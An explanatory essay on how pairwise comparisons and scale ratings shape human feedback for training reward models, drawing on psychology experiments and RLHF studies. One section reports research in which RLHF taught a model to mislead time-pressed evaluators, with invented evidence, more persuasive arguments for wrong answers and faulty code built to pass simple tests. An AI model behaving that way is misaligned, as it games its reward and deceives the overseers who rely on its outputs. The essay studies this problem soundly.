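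But each choice covers two clips, and participants got through more clips per minute when choosing (about 17) than when rating (about 14). Two good-or-bad ratings also show which clip is better only if they differ. Ratings were easier partly because they required less detailed judgments. With one robot, a choice took more than twice as long as a rating, mainly because participants had to compare clips that looked very similar. A person rating those clips could call both good. White and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model trained on ratings may be less refined, because it doesn't learn to tell apart clips with the same rating.

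The number of questions matters too. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with paralysis how a kitchen robot should behave. A questionnaire about settings such as speed took them about four minutes, and free comments took about six. A full set of comparisons would have required 153 choices, so the researchers stopped people after 30 minutes, when they had completed 41 on average. Participants rated the workload of comparisons higher than that of free comments on every NASA-TLX scale, but those ratings reflect half an hour of comparisons rather than a single one. Time alone doesn't measure how much effort people feel, since participants found commenting less mentally demanding than the questionnaire even though it took longer.

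These studies suggest that a comparison takes more effort than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and less than pointing out which parts are good, so they give little support to the idea that comparisons are generally easier. A rating with five or seven levels might be harder than a comparison, but neither Koppol and colleagues nor White and colleagues tested this in their workload studies.

### From short clips to long texts

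Two short clips are much easier to remember clearly than two long answers. *onPanda* (2026) presents a tool that lets annotators correct a model's output piece by piece. Three annotators rated their workload at 3.1 out of 10 with this tool, compared with 5.4 and 6.8 with two existing annotation tools. One of them complained that ranking "forced me to hold a very long context in mind", a problem that barely arises with short clips. This is limited evidence about formats, because the study had only three annotators and compared whole tools.

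*CQA-Eval* (2025) asked annotators to judge long answers to medical questions, either as a whole or sentence by sentence. One annotator found single sentences tricky because they had to be put back in context. Another found them more mentally demanding but preferred them because the annotations had more depth, so careful raters don't necessarily want the less demanding format. Researchers sometimes don't measure effort at all. *Tell me why* (2024) assumes that marking the better and worse parts of a robot's behaviour takes more mental effort than giving a plain preference, but it tested its method with a simulated rater, which doesn't get tired.

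With long texts, raters probably spend most of their time reading and checking, whether they score one answer or choose between two. At 240 words per minute, a rater with two minutes can read four-fifths of one 600-word answer, or two-fifths of each of two. If raters spend the same total time on a comparison as on a rating, they read each answer less thoroughly when comparing, even if the final decision is easier. None of these studies compared choosing with scoring on texts of that length, so the results from clips are weak evidence about long texts.

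### Easy cues for hard questions

When a question is hard, people often answer an easier one without noticing. In 2002 Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick called this attribute substitution. A rater who should pick the more accurate of two answers to a tax question may instead pick the one that is longer, more fluent or more confident. These cues take seconds to judge, and they can be useful, since people who know a subject often have more to say about it. But they mislead the rater when an answer is long, fluent or confident and also inaccurate.

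Substitution can do more damage to a reward model than guessing. If careful raters would choose answer A over answer B 90% of the time, but 30% of raters guess instead, A's win rate falls from 90% to 78% and its margin from 2.20 to about 1.27, but A still comes out ahead. If careful raters would split evenly between two answers, but 30% of raters always pick the longer one, the longer answer wins 65% of comparisons and gets a margin of about 0.62 for its length alone. Collecting more comparisons from the same mix of raters would make the estimate of that margin more precise but wouldn't correct it.

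Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) looked for this effect in two experiments in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. In the first, one group of crowdworkers checked 900 outputs for ten kinds of error, and another group gave the same outputs an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information from the prompt had much less effect. The group giving overall scores could choose their own criteria, so they may have cared less about facts. They may also have missed the errors, since false claims are harder to spot than refusals.

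The second experiment helps separate these explanations because Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers directly whether outputs contained factual errors. The researchers gave five models hidden instructions to answer cautiously or assertively, and checked a subset of the outputs themselves as a reference. The table gives the share of outputs with a factual error, leaving out refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
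|---|---|---|
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers rated the assertive outputs as the most accurate, while the researchers rated them as the least accurate. Judging from their percentages, the researchers checked only about 50 to 60 outputs of each kind, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could partly be chance. The gap between the two groups on assertive outputs is too large to be chance, but some of it may come from how the researchers combined answers. In the first experiment, they took the most common verdict among four annotations, and they used a similar procedure in the second. If only one of four raters looks up a claim and finds an error, the other three outvote that rater.

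In the first experiment, the researchers sometimes showed raters a response to a different prompt. Raters scored it lower than the genuine response more than 97% of the time, so they weren't careless. But they also marked these misplaced responses as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither quality depends on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an overall impression first and let it influence their other judgements. Asking about each error separately therefore doesn't fully prevent substitution, because raters can use their answer to one question as a cue for the next.

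Judging by their pay, raters seem to have had little time to check outputs for errors. They received £0.60 for checking a pair, and median pay was more than £13 an hour, which works out at less than three minutes per pair. In that time they had to read a prompt and two responses and check both for several kinds of error, with instructions to use Google or Wikipedia for the facts. Giving a pair an overall score paid half as much, which works out at less than a minute and a half.

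Raters also preferred longer outputs, until repetition became a problem, and the correlation between quality and assertiveness scores was 0.68. But raters judged assertiveness by answering how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, and a good answer is often persuasive for good reasons. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show that people mistook confidence for quality. The experiment with hidden instructions is much better evidence that they did.

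### Three minutes with a long passage

A model trained to please raters can learn to produce the cues they rely on. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes the model's mistakes harder to catch. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of whom said they were teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program the model had written was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

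RLHF barely improved correctness, but evaluators approved the outputs more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. For programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. After training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. Its faulty programs were harder to read but passed the evaluators' simple tests more often.

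The evaluators were making an effort. A correct verdict on a passage paid twice as much as a wrong one, and people used the full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. When judging programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,700 words, which takes about a quarter of an hour to read at normal speed. Nobody could judge that much text properly in three minutes, which is enough time to read the argument and search for a few phrases. The evaluator therefore has to rely on how good the argument sounds.

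Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit, so their study can't show how much of the effect came from time pressure. They used two reward models for the questions about passages. One was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users compare two models' answers. The other was trained on judgments from people who evaluated arguments about the passages with no time limit and instructions to do their best. Acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 24 points with each, so giving more time to the people who supply the training data may not be enough. Training directly on whether answers were correct misled evaluators much less, which suggests that the problem was flaws in the learned reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. For programs, the researchers had too little human data to train a reward model, so they rewarded passing two simple tests after seeing in a pilot that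 people relied on such tests.

This experiment and the one by Hosking and colleagues both used models that are small and dated by 2026 standards, so the exact percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems. The evaluators in the later study also judged whether an output was correct and stated their confidence, rather than choosing between two outputs. Wen and colleagues leave open whether finer-grained feedback would hold up better. A comparison could help evaluators by setting a sound argument beside a false one, but they would have twice as much to read in the same three minutes.

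### When to ask for the rating

Ordinary users, unlike hired evaluators, can sometimes judge an assistant by what it helped them produce, but the results from different assistants may be too similar for them to notice a difference. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) gave people feedback on their writing from AI personas that ranged from strongly flattering to objective. On a five-point scale, drafts improved by 0.24 points with the most flattering persona and by 0.34 with the objective one. The differences between personas were not significant after adjusting for the task and the quality of the first draft. If users in such a setting prefer one persona, they are probably responding to something other than the quality of the finished text.

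Ratings can fall even when the result improves. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Microsoft Research experiment in which 297 people each wrote two workplace briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, about half used an interface that made them specify their goal and break down the task before the assistant produced a draft. For the second, everyone used the ordinary chat interface.

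An AI judge, which saw the text without its formatting, scored the first briefs 0.09 points higher on a four-point scale when people used the extra steps. Human raters, who saw a smaller sample with the formatting intact, scored them 0.44 points higher. But people who used the extra steps rated the assistant 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale. They also felt less in control and reported a workload of 4.7 out of 10, compared with 4.0 in the other group. A reward model trained to match those helpfulness ratings would learn to favor the interface that produced the worse briefs.

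The low ratings weren't necessarily mistaken. The extra steps raised the average time from 16 minutes to 28, and someone might reasonably decide that a slightly better brief wasn't worth the time. The question also didn't specify whether "helpful" meant improving the result or getting the job done. Participants used only one of the two interfaces for the first brief, so they couldn't directly see what the extra steps had added.

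Some of the benefits came after people had given their rating. Those who had used the extra steps on their first brief wrote better second briefs without them. Three days later, 65% of them could recall the topic of their first brief, compared with 46% of the others, though only about half of the participants returned for that test. The added workload had largely disappeared by the second brief. A rating taken straight after the first task could therefore reflect all of the added workload but only part of the benefit.

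Kewenig and colleagues asked about helpfulness only once, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have given higher ratings later. Participants might have remembered the annoyance and never noticed the improvement. To find out, researchers could ask some participants for ratings immediately and others after three days, and show half of each group a brief written without the extra steps.

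## What does choosing between two answers demand, and what does it favour?

A rater has to do several things before clicking on the better answer. Suppose a user asks how to get a deposit back from a landlord. Answer A drafts a friendly letter to the landlord. Answer B explains the legal deadline for returning deposits and how to bring a small claim. The rater reads A, then reads B while trying to remember A. Few people remember a page of text in detail, so after reading B the rater has a general impression of A and a few specifics, and must scroll back for the rest. The rater then compares the corresponding parts, such as what each answer says about timing. Some differences will favour A and others B, so the rater has to decide which matter more.

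Choosing between two answers is attractive mainly because the rater never has to say how good either one is. The theory behind this format is almost a century old.

### Thurstone's law of comparative judgement

People who compare the same two things several times don't always pick the same one. The American psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), explained this by supposing that a person's impression of a thing fluctuates. An essay may seem excellent on Monday and merely good on Tuesday. Thurstone defined a scale on which the impressions of each thing form a bell curve. The centre of the curve is the thing's scale value, S, and its spread is a standard deviation, σ. On each occasion, the person picks whichever thing makes the better impression at that moment. The law is

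S(A) − S(B) = x × √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B)

Here x is A's win rate converted into standard deviations of a bell curve. It is 0 if A wins half the comparisons, 0.67 if A wins 75% and 1.28 if A wins 90%. The correlation r measures how closely the two impressions rise and fall together.

In the simplest version, which Thurstone called Case V, every item has the same spread and r is zero. The gap between A and B is then 1.41 times x, in units of σ, so win rates of 75% and 90% correspond to gaps of 0.95 and 1.81. In the Bradley-Terry model, the margins for the same win rates are 1.10 and 2.20, which is almost the same result on a slightly larger scale.

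Jones and Davies (2023) write in *Comparative judgement in education research* that comparative judgement assumes people are consistent in relative judgements and inconsistent in absolute ones. The method can't assume perfect consistency in relative judgements, because Thurstone's scale, like the Bradley-Terry model, can't measure how far apart two items are when everyone chooses the same one.

The correlation r explains much of the format's appeal. Thurstone pointed out that someone in a generous mood will think better of both items, so the mood largely cancels out. If the gap is 0.95 and r is 0.5, A wins 83% of the time instead of 75%. Differences between people cancel out in a similar way, since a strict rater who never gives full marks and a lenient one who often does can still agree that A is better. The editorial *Validity, reliability and efficiency of comparative judgement to assess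 student work* notes that severity plays no part when assessors only have to say which piece of work is better.

Case V can mislead when one answer is harder to judge than the other. If the gap is still 0.95 but impressions of B vary twice as much as impressions of A, A's win rate falls from 75% to about 67%. A developer who assumes equal spreads will mistake raters' uncertainty about B for a smaller gap between the answers. This could easily happen with technical answers, which may seem impressive or confusing depending on how carefully the rater reads them.

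Thurstone first formulated the law for one person judging each pair many times, whereas developers usually ask many people once. He thought the law would also hold for a group, as long as it was not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". Raters of AI outputs may well be split, since some people like a chatbot to be warm and others find it grating. Jones and Davies describe a standard check for assessors whose choices depart from the consensus, and suggest removing their decisions if the departure is large. Removing them makes sense if the assessor has misunderstood how to mark an essay, but if raters disagree about values, it could remove a minority's view from the data.

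### Facts without a counterpart

In 1995 the psychologists Arthur Markman and Douglas Medin asked people to choose between video games and explain why. In their justifications, people referred more to differences in features that both games' descriptions covered (alignable differences) than to features that appeared in only one description (nonalignable differences).

*Alignability and Attribute Importance in Choice* (Lindemann and Markman, 1996) tested whether this still happens when the unmatched fact is important. Fifty-six people at Columbia University chose between fictitious colleges for a younger sibling. Each person judged four pairs. In each pair, two topics appeared in both descriptions and two facts appeared in only one. Thirty-two people typed a justification after choosing, and 24 thought aloud while they chose. The table gives the average number of facts each person mentioned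 over the four choices.

| Type of fact | Typed: in both descriptions | Typed: in one only | Aloud: in both descriptions | Aloud: in one only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More important | 1.72 | 0.91 | 3.17 | 1.58 |
| Less important | 1.22 | 0.87 | 2.92 | 2.08 |

People thinking aloud mentioned less important facts that had a counterpart in the other option almost twice as often as more important facts that had none. One participant compared two colleges on how accessible their professors were and how many programmes they offered, then said the colleges were "just really similar". The participant never mentioned that one college had an excellent academic reputation or that the other strongly emphasised teaching.

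The experiment recorded what people mentioned, which may differ from what swayed them. It was also a weak test of whether importance matters, because a separate group rated even the "less important" facts between 2.7 and 3.6 out of 5 for importance, compared with 3.8 to 4.4 for the others. This weakness doesn't affect the contrast between facts with and without a counterpart. In 2004, the psychologists Zachary Estes and Uri Hasson challenged the more general claim that alignable differences are more salient, and the dispute continued.

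Lindemann and Markman's explanation is that people find it hard to tell how good an isolated fact is. They had other participants rate how positive each statement about a college was, from 1 to 7. When people saw a favourable statement next to a neutral one on the same topic, the ratings differed by 2.22 points on average. When they saw only one of the two, the difference was 1.11. These figures exclude four of the 16 pairs, in which people didn't clearly prefer the favourable statement. Comparisons therefore have the advantage of making a difference easier to see when the two answers differ on the same point.

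When two answers take different approaches, raters can compare fewer of their merits directly. In the deposit example, only A includes a letter and only B explains the small claims process. But raters can always compare length, tone and layout. If they behave like the college choosers, these qualities will count for more when the answers differ in substance, and the choice will be weaker evidence of which approach the rater thinks is better. This is an extrapolation from descriptions a few sentences long.

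The same problem could affect warnings. Suppose only one of two answers about cleaning a bathroom mentions that bleach and acidic cleaners produce a toxic gas when mixed. A rater who already knows this will notice that the other answer omits it, but one who doesn't may regard the warning as a small bonus or as padding. Lindemann and Markman cite earlier research in which bicycle experts were more likely than novices to take missing information into account, so expertise probably helps.

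### The most important quality gets extra weight

Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic showed in 1988 that people put more weight on the most important attribute when they choose between two options than when they adjust the options to be equally good. They called this the prominence effect. In one experiment, they told people that about 600 people died each year in traffic accidents in Israel and described two safety programmes. One would reduce deaths to 500 a year at a cost of $55 million, and the other to 570 at a cost of $12 million. When asked to choose, 67% picked the programme that saved more lives.

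Other participants did a matching task, in which they saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. For instance, someone who finds them equally attractive when the programme that saves more lives costs $40 million should reject that programme at $55 million. By this reasoning, only 4% of the matching answers favoured the programme that saved more lives.

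The effect was smaller when people had to hire a production engineer. One candidate scored 86 for technical knowledge and 76 for human relations, while the other scored 78 and 91. People chose the technically stronger candidate 65% of the time, but only 34% of the matching answers favoured that candidate.

Tversky and colleagues suggested that choosing encourages qualitative reasoning. Saying "this one saves more lives" is easier than working out how many dollars a life is worth, and easier to defend. Matching requires a number, so people have to think about how much of one attribute they would trade for the other.

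An invented example shows what this could do to preference data. Suppose answer A scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for warmth, while answer B scores 6 and 7. A rater who gives the two qualities equal weight should prefer B:

A: 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.0
B: 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 7 = 6.5

If the act of choosing raises the weight on accuracy to 0.7 and lowers the weight on warmth to 0.3, the rater picks A:

A: 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8
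B: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 = 6.3

The preference switches from B to A when the weight on accuracy passes 0.6. A matching task might reveal a discrepancy between how raters weigh the answers and which one they choose. If asked how warm A would have to be to equal B, a rater who weights warmth and accuracy equally would say 5. A's warmth is 4, so that response implies a preference for B, even though the same rater picks A when asked to choose.

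The choice would teach the reward model that this rater would give up a lot of warmth for accuracy. Whether that is a mistake depends on which weights represent the rater's values, and the experiments don't establish this. Many developers would be happy for accuracy to take priority. The effect is more worrying when the most prominent quality is one the rater, on reflection, would sometimes give up for others. For instance, raters told to pick the safer answer may choose one that is slightly safer and nearly useless.

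Recording how strongly a rater prefers one answer, as developers commonly do, probably doesn't remove the effect. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* reports that people favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often in choices and strength-of-preference judgements than in matching. Rating scales fell in between.

A shift in weights may not fully explain why preferences depend on the kind of answer people give. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) asked people to judge gambles by rating their attractiveness and by stating a buying price. The two methods ranked the gambles differently, but the data didn't fit Tversky and colleagues' theory of changing weights. Mellers and colleagues proposed that people combine the information differently for each kind of response. If so, developers couldn't correct the distortion simply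 by adjusting how much accuracy or warmth counts.

### Which answer comes first

Position can affect a choice even when the options are identical. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best quality. About 40% picked the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Almost all the shoppers denied that position could have influenced them. One of Lindemann and Markman's participants, however, said while thinking aloud that they kept picking the universities on the right.

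Order can also change which features people notice. David Houston, Steven Sherman and Sara Baker reported in 1989 that people tend to judge the second option by how it differs from the first. People tended to prefer the second option when the two had different good features and the same bad ones, and the first when they had different bad features and the same good ones. If raters do the same, then when two answers have the same strengths but different errors, the one read first would have an advantage.

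Developers can reduce the damage from raters who favour one side by placing answers at random, but this doesn't remove it altogether. Suppose 20% of raters always pick the left-hand answer and the rest pick A 75% of the time. If A always appeared on the left, it would win 80% of comparisons. With random placement it would win 70%, which is still below the 75% it wins among the other raters.

### Forced choices and ties

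Thurstone's method doesn't allow people to call two items equal, so a rater who sees almost no difference still has to pick one. Over many raters, these picks can reveal a slight preference that most of them would have struggled to put into words. Jones and Davies show that close pairs are more informative, because the information in a comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one item wins. In their example, a pair with p = 0.53 contributes 0.249, about three times as much as the 0.082 from a pair with p = 0.91.

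Raters also disagree most on close pairs. In OpenAI's early work on summaries, researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. A tie option would let raters report that they can't see a difference, but the developer then has to decide what a tie means. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters pick A and 40 pick B when forced to choose. With a tie option, 37 might call it a tie, leaving 40 votes for A and 23 for B.

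| Treatment | A's share | Reward margin |
|---|---|---|
| Force a choice | 60% | 0.41 |
| Allow ties, then discard them | 63% | 0.55 |
| Allow ties, then count each as half a win | 58.5% | 0.34 |

Discarding ties exaggerates A's lead because it removes the raters who found the answers most alike. Statisticians have extended the Bradley-Terry model to avoid this, for example by assuming that raters declare a tie whenever they perceive a difference smaller than some threshold.

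Forcing a choice may also favour answers with no great strengths or weaknesses. Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson found in 2003 that options that were average in every respect lost some of their relative share when people could decline to choose. Raters may not behave the same way, since declining to buy something is different from calling two texts equal.

### When choices go round in a circle

Comparisons can also produce choices that no single ranking can explain. This can happen when a rater picks the more accurate answer unless the accuracy scores differ by less than 2, in which case the rater treats them as equal and picks the warmer answer.

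| Answer | Accuracy | Warmth |
|---|---|---|
| P | 8 | 4 |
| Q | 7 | 6 |
| R | 6 | 8 |

The rater picks Q over P and R over Q, because in both pairs the accuracy scores differ by only 1 point. But the rater picks P over R, because P is 2 points more accurate. These choices are intransitive, so a reward model that gives each answer a single score can't reproduce all three. The best it can do is score the answers equally. It would then predict that the rater has no preference in any pair, although the rater follows a clear rule.

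In 1969 Tversky produced cycles like this with a series of gambles, each with a slightly lower chance of winning and a slightly higher prize than the last. But he had selected participants who had already shown signs of the pattern. In 2011 Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober argued that most apparent evidence for intransitive preferences fits people whose preferences vary over time but are transitive at any moment. Cycles within one person may therefore be rare. Cycles can also arise in a group whose members are all consistent, if different majorities prefer P to R, R to Q and Q to P.

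### From pairs to rankings

Asking raters to rank several answers produces many comparisons at once, and the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of answers. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model published in 2022, OpenAI had people rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine.

The 36 pairs from a ranking of nine answers contain less information than 36 separate judgements. If a rater misreads the best answer and ranks it last, eight pairs are wrong. OpenAI found that its reward model overfitted when it was trained on pairs from the same ranking as if they were unrelated examples, so the company trained on all the pairs from each prompt together. A ranking also hides intransitive preferences, because a rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can't record all three preferences in one list.

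Jones and Davies suggest that ranking may suit sets of five items or fewer. Best-worst choice is less work than ranking because the rater picks only the best and the worst of a small set. With four answers, these two picks settle five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of the two middle answers unknown. With five answers, they settle seven of the ten pairs.

In 2017, Svetlana Kiritchenko and Saif Mohammad compared best-worst choices with a rating scale by asking people how positive or negative various English words and phrases were. With the same total number of annotations, best-worst choices gave more reliable scores. But people can take in four phrases at a glance, while four 600-word answers take ten minutes to read at 240 words per minute. That is less than the 25 minutes needed to read five separate pairs, but the rater has to keep four long texts in mind.

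In *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) tested two ways of judging sets of five summaries. Six trained annotators at Google first used a familiar interface to pick the best summary. They then used a new one to rank as many of the best summaries as they wished. The new interface also let them highlight a word wherever it appeared in the article and the summaries. The annotators worked on 500 documents with each interface.

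The researchers measured agreement on the top summary using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Average kappa was 0.59 with the old interface and 0.46 with the new one, and the task took longer with the new one. Gooding and colleagues suggest that ranking was more demanding, but annotators had used the old interface for at least six months and had never seen the new one. Agreement rose to 0.52 over the last 100 annotations, so inexperience probably explains some of the drop. The study changed the task and the highlighting tool at the same time, so it can't separate their effects.

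All six annotators said that highlighting was useful, although one of them never highlighted a word. Gooding and colleagues suspect that people may praise a tool to please their employer. They also found a relationship between how often annotators changed their top choice and how well they agreed with one another. An interface that records these changes could therefore identify uncertain choices without annotators having to give a separate confidence rating.

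### What schools have learned from comparing essays

Schools and exam researchers have used comparisons to grade pupils' work, a method called "comparative judgement". Assessors see two essays and decide which is better, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the choices into scores. Jones and Davies say that assessors usually need no training. In one example they give, two independent groups judged the same 18 test answers, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.90.

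This reliability requires many judgements of each essay. *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (2019) examined 49 assessments and found that a reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, while 0.90 took 26 to 37. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences rather than measurement error. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) analysed 101 datasets from several disciplines and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. They also recommend aiming for 0.80 on the most widely used measure of reliability, rather than the usual 0.70. Software that chooses pairs based on earlier results can inflate that measure, so Jones and Davies advise pairing items at random.

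Each decision is quick. No More Marking's *Judging GCSE English*, an analysis by a company that runs comparative judgement for schools, reports a median of 23 seconds per decision for writing essays and 22 seconds for reading essays. With 120 pupils and ten judgements per pupil, 12 teachers would each make 100 decisions in about 38 minutes. More recently, No More Marking gave a figure of 27 to 34 seconds per decision for its 2025–26 assessments.

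At normal reading speed, 23 seconds is enough for about 90 words, so teachers must often be skimming. In *Comparative Judgement*, an account of the method's pros and cons, the English exam board AQA accepts that quick judgements may be valid for short pieces of writing but doubts that they work for extended essays. AQA also points out that it is often difficult to tell what a decision was based on, which would make it hard for a pupil to appeal. Developers who record only choices have the same difficulty working out the reasons for them.

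The high reliability of comparative judgement may not come from comparing. Benton and Gallacher studied GCSE English essays that had received both comparative judgements and several sets of conventional marks. They tested how well each method's scores predicted pupils' results in other assessments. Conventional marks predicted these results better when the researchers combined several markers' scores and adjusted them statistically. They concluded that the number of judgements per essay and the statistical model could explain any advantage of comparative judgement.

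By contrast, OpenAI collected only about one judgement per comparison in its work on summaries. Labellers agreed with one another 72% of the time. Taking the most common answer from three labellers raised this to 77%, but OpenAI preferred to label more summaries instead. Schools achieve reliability by judging every essay ten or twenty times, so their results are not evidence that a single comparison between two AI answers is reliable.

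## What does scoring an answer on a scale demand?

A rater who scores a single answer has half as much to read as one who compares two, but has to supply their own standard of comparison. A rater shown only the friendly letter to the landlord from the deposit example first forms an impression of it. They then need something to measure it against, such as other letters they have seen chatbots write, the letter they would have written, or the last answer they scored. Finally, they have to decide whether the impression is worth a 3 or a 4. Decades of experiments suggest that people are surprisingly bad at this last step, which choosing between two answers doesn't require.

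### How many levels can people tell apart?

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed experiments in which people labelled one thing at a time. In one, listeners tried to identify tones by their assigned numbers. They never confused two or three tones, but they made frequent mistakes with five or more, and spreading the tones over a much wider range of pitch hardly helped. Miller expressed the limit in bits, where each additional bit doubles the number of levels a person can identify. The limit for pitch was about 2.5 bits, or six tones. The average across pitch, loudness, taste, size, colour and other simple qualities was 2.6 bits, or six to seven levels.

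In another of these experiments, people judged the position of a pointer between two marks. In one version they could answer with any number from 0 to 100, and in the other only with the positions that occurred. Their answers conveyed about 3.25 bits in both versions, enough to distinguish roughly ten positions. A slider with 100 positions may therefore record distinctions that the rater can't make reliably.

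People can tell more things apart when those things differ in several ways at once, which helps explain how they recognise hundreds of faces. Answers also differ in many ways, but Miller found that each added dimension raised the limit by less than people could manage on that dimension alone. People managed 1.9 bits for saltiness, and only 2.3 bits when they judged saltiness and sweetness together. A single helpfulness score also requires raters to combine all the dimensions into one. The experiments didn't involve judging text, so six or seven levels is only a rough guide for raters. Averaging many raters' scores can reveal finer differences than any one of them can report.

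### Scores that lean on earlier scores

People can tell two neighbouring tones apart almost perfectly when an experiment uses only those two, but they often confuse the same tones in a larger set, so the limit doesn't come from poor hearing. Stewart, Brown and Chater (2005), in *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, proposed that people estimate how far the current item differs from the previous one and adjust their previous answer accordingly, without consulting a lasting memory of absolute levels. This would explain why responses lean towards the item just before and, more weakly, away from items further back.

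Other psychologists dispute this account. One group objected in 2007 that it fails to predict how accurate people are after a large jump between items. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that it does predict the improvement in accuracy but underestimates its size. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* reports further experiments that count against the account. But the dispute is about the mechanism behind the effects of order, which were strong in every experiment of this kind that Stewart and colleagues knew of. Participants in many of these experiments learned the correct answer after each item, which raters seldom do.

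Order seems to affect judgements of text too. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) asked annotators to score how subjective 1,000 texts were. One annotator said afterwards that a run of subjective texts might have made them look for signs of objectivity in the next one and score it as more objective. Studies of real decisions have found different order effects. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) cites evidence that later items tend to rank higher, but also that interviewers grade a candidate more harshly after being generous to earlier ones. A developer therefore can't apply one standard correction for order.

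### The same answer in better company

A score also depends on the whole set of items the rater has in mind. Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory, which he summarises in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, describes a score as a compromise between two positions:

J = wR + (1 − w)F

R is the item's position between the worst (0) and the best (1) in the set. F is its rank, scaled from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The weight w is often close to one half, and J is the judgement before the rater converts it to the scale.

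Imagine that answers have a true quality between 0 and 100, and that one answer has a quality of 60. In an early batch, the five answers have qualities of 20, 30, 40, 60 and 70. In a later batch, from a better model, they have qualities of 50, 60, 75, 85 and 90. With w at one half and a scale from 1 to 5:

| Batch | R | F | J | Score (1 + 4J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.775 | 4.1 |
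| Later | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.0 |

The answer loses two points even though its text is the same. In the later batch, the answer with a quality of 75 gets about 3.3, less than the answer with a quality of 60 got in the early batch. The average score is about 3 in both batches, although average quality rose from 44 to 72.

In a 1968 experiment, Parducci had people turn over cards to win small sums and rate how satisfying each sum was, from 1 to 7. One group won between 1 and 21 cents a turn, mostly sums near the top of that range. The other won between 7 and 27 cents, mostly near the bottom. Both groups averaged 14 cents a turn, but the first group's ratings averaged 4.5 and the second's 3.4. The formula predicted 4.5 and 3.5. There are competing theories of how context changes such judgements, and Birnbaum and Rouvere (2023), in *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction*, designed experiments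 to compare six.

### When the model improves between rounds

Developers often collect feedback in rounds, each on the outputs of a newer model. If raters adjust their standards to the outputs they see, a 4 from the first round and a 4 from the fifth mean different things. Researchers in speech synthesis have studied this problem closely because they have long relied on the mean opinion score, the average of listeners' ratings from 1 to 5.

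In *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, Cooper and Yamagishi (2023) started from a test in which listeners had rated 187 voices together. They then ran tests with only the top half, the top quarter and so on, down to the top 11. In the original test, none of those 11 had received a rating of 1. When listeners heard only those 11, they gave many 1s, even though five of the 11 were recordings of human speech. The score of the lowest-ranked of the 11 fell by 1.28 points.

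The new tests used different listeners, so context may not explain the whole drop. Listeners also kept some sense of absolute quality, since they still gave high scores more often than low ones. So the two-point fall calculated with the formula in the example above is probably too large for raters who remember bad answers.

The order of items tends to change less than their scores. Cooper and Yamagishi describe a study in which three older systems each lost a full point when listeners heard them alongside four modern ones, but kept their ranking. In an earlier experiment, reported in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (2021), the same researchers found strong correlations between voices' original scores and new ones. But differences between similar voices are less stable. Among the top 11, the correlation between the original scores and those from the narrowest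 test was only 0.42. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) warns that a mean opinion score obtained in isolation can't be compared with scores in other papers.

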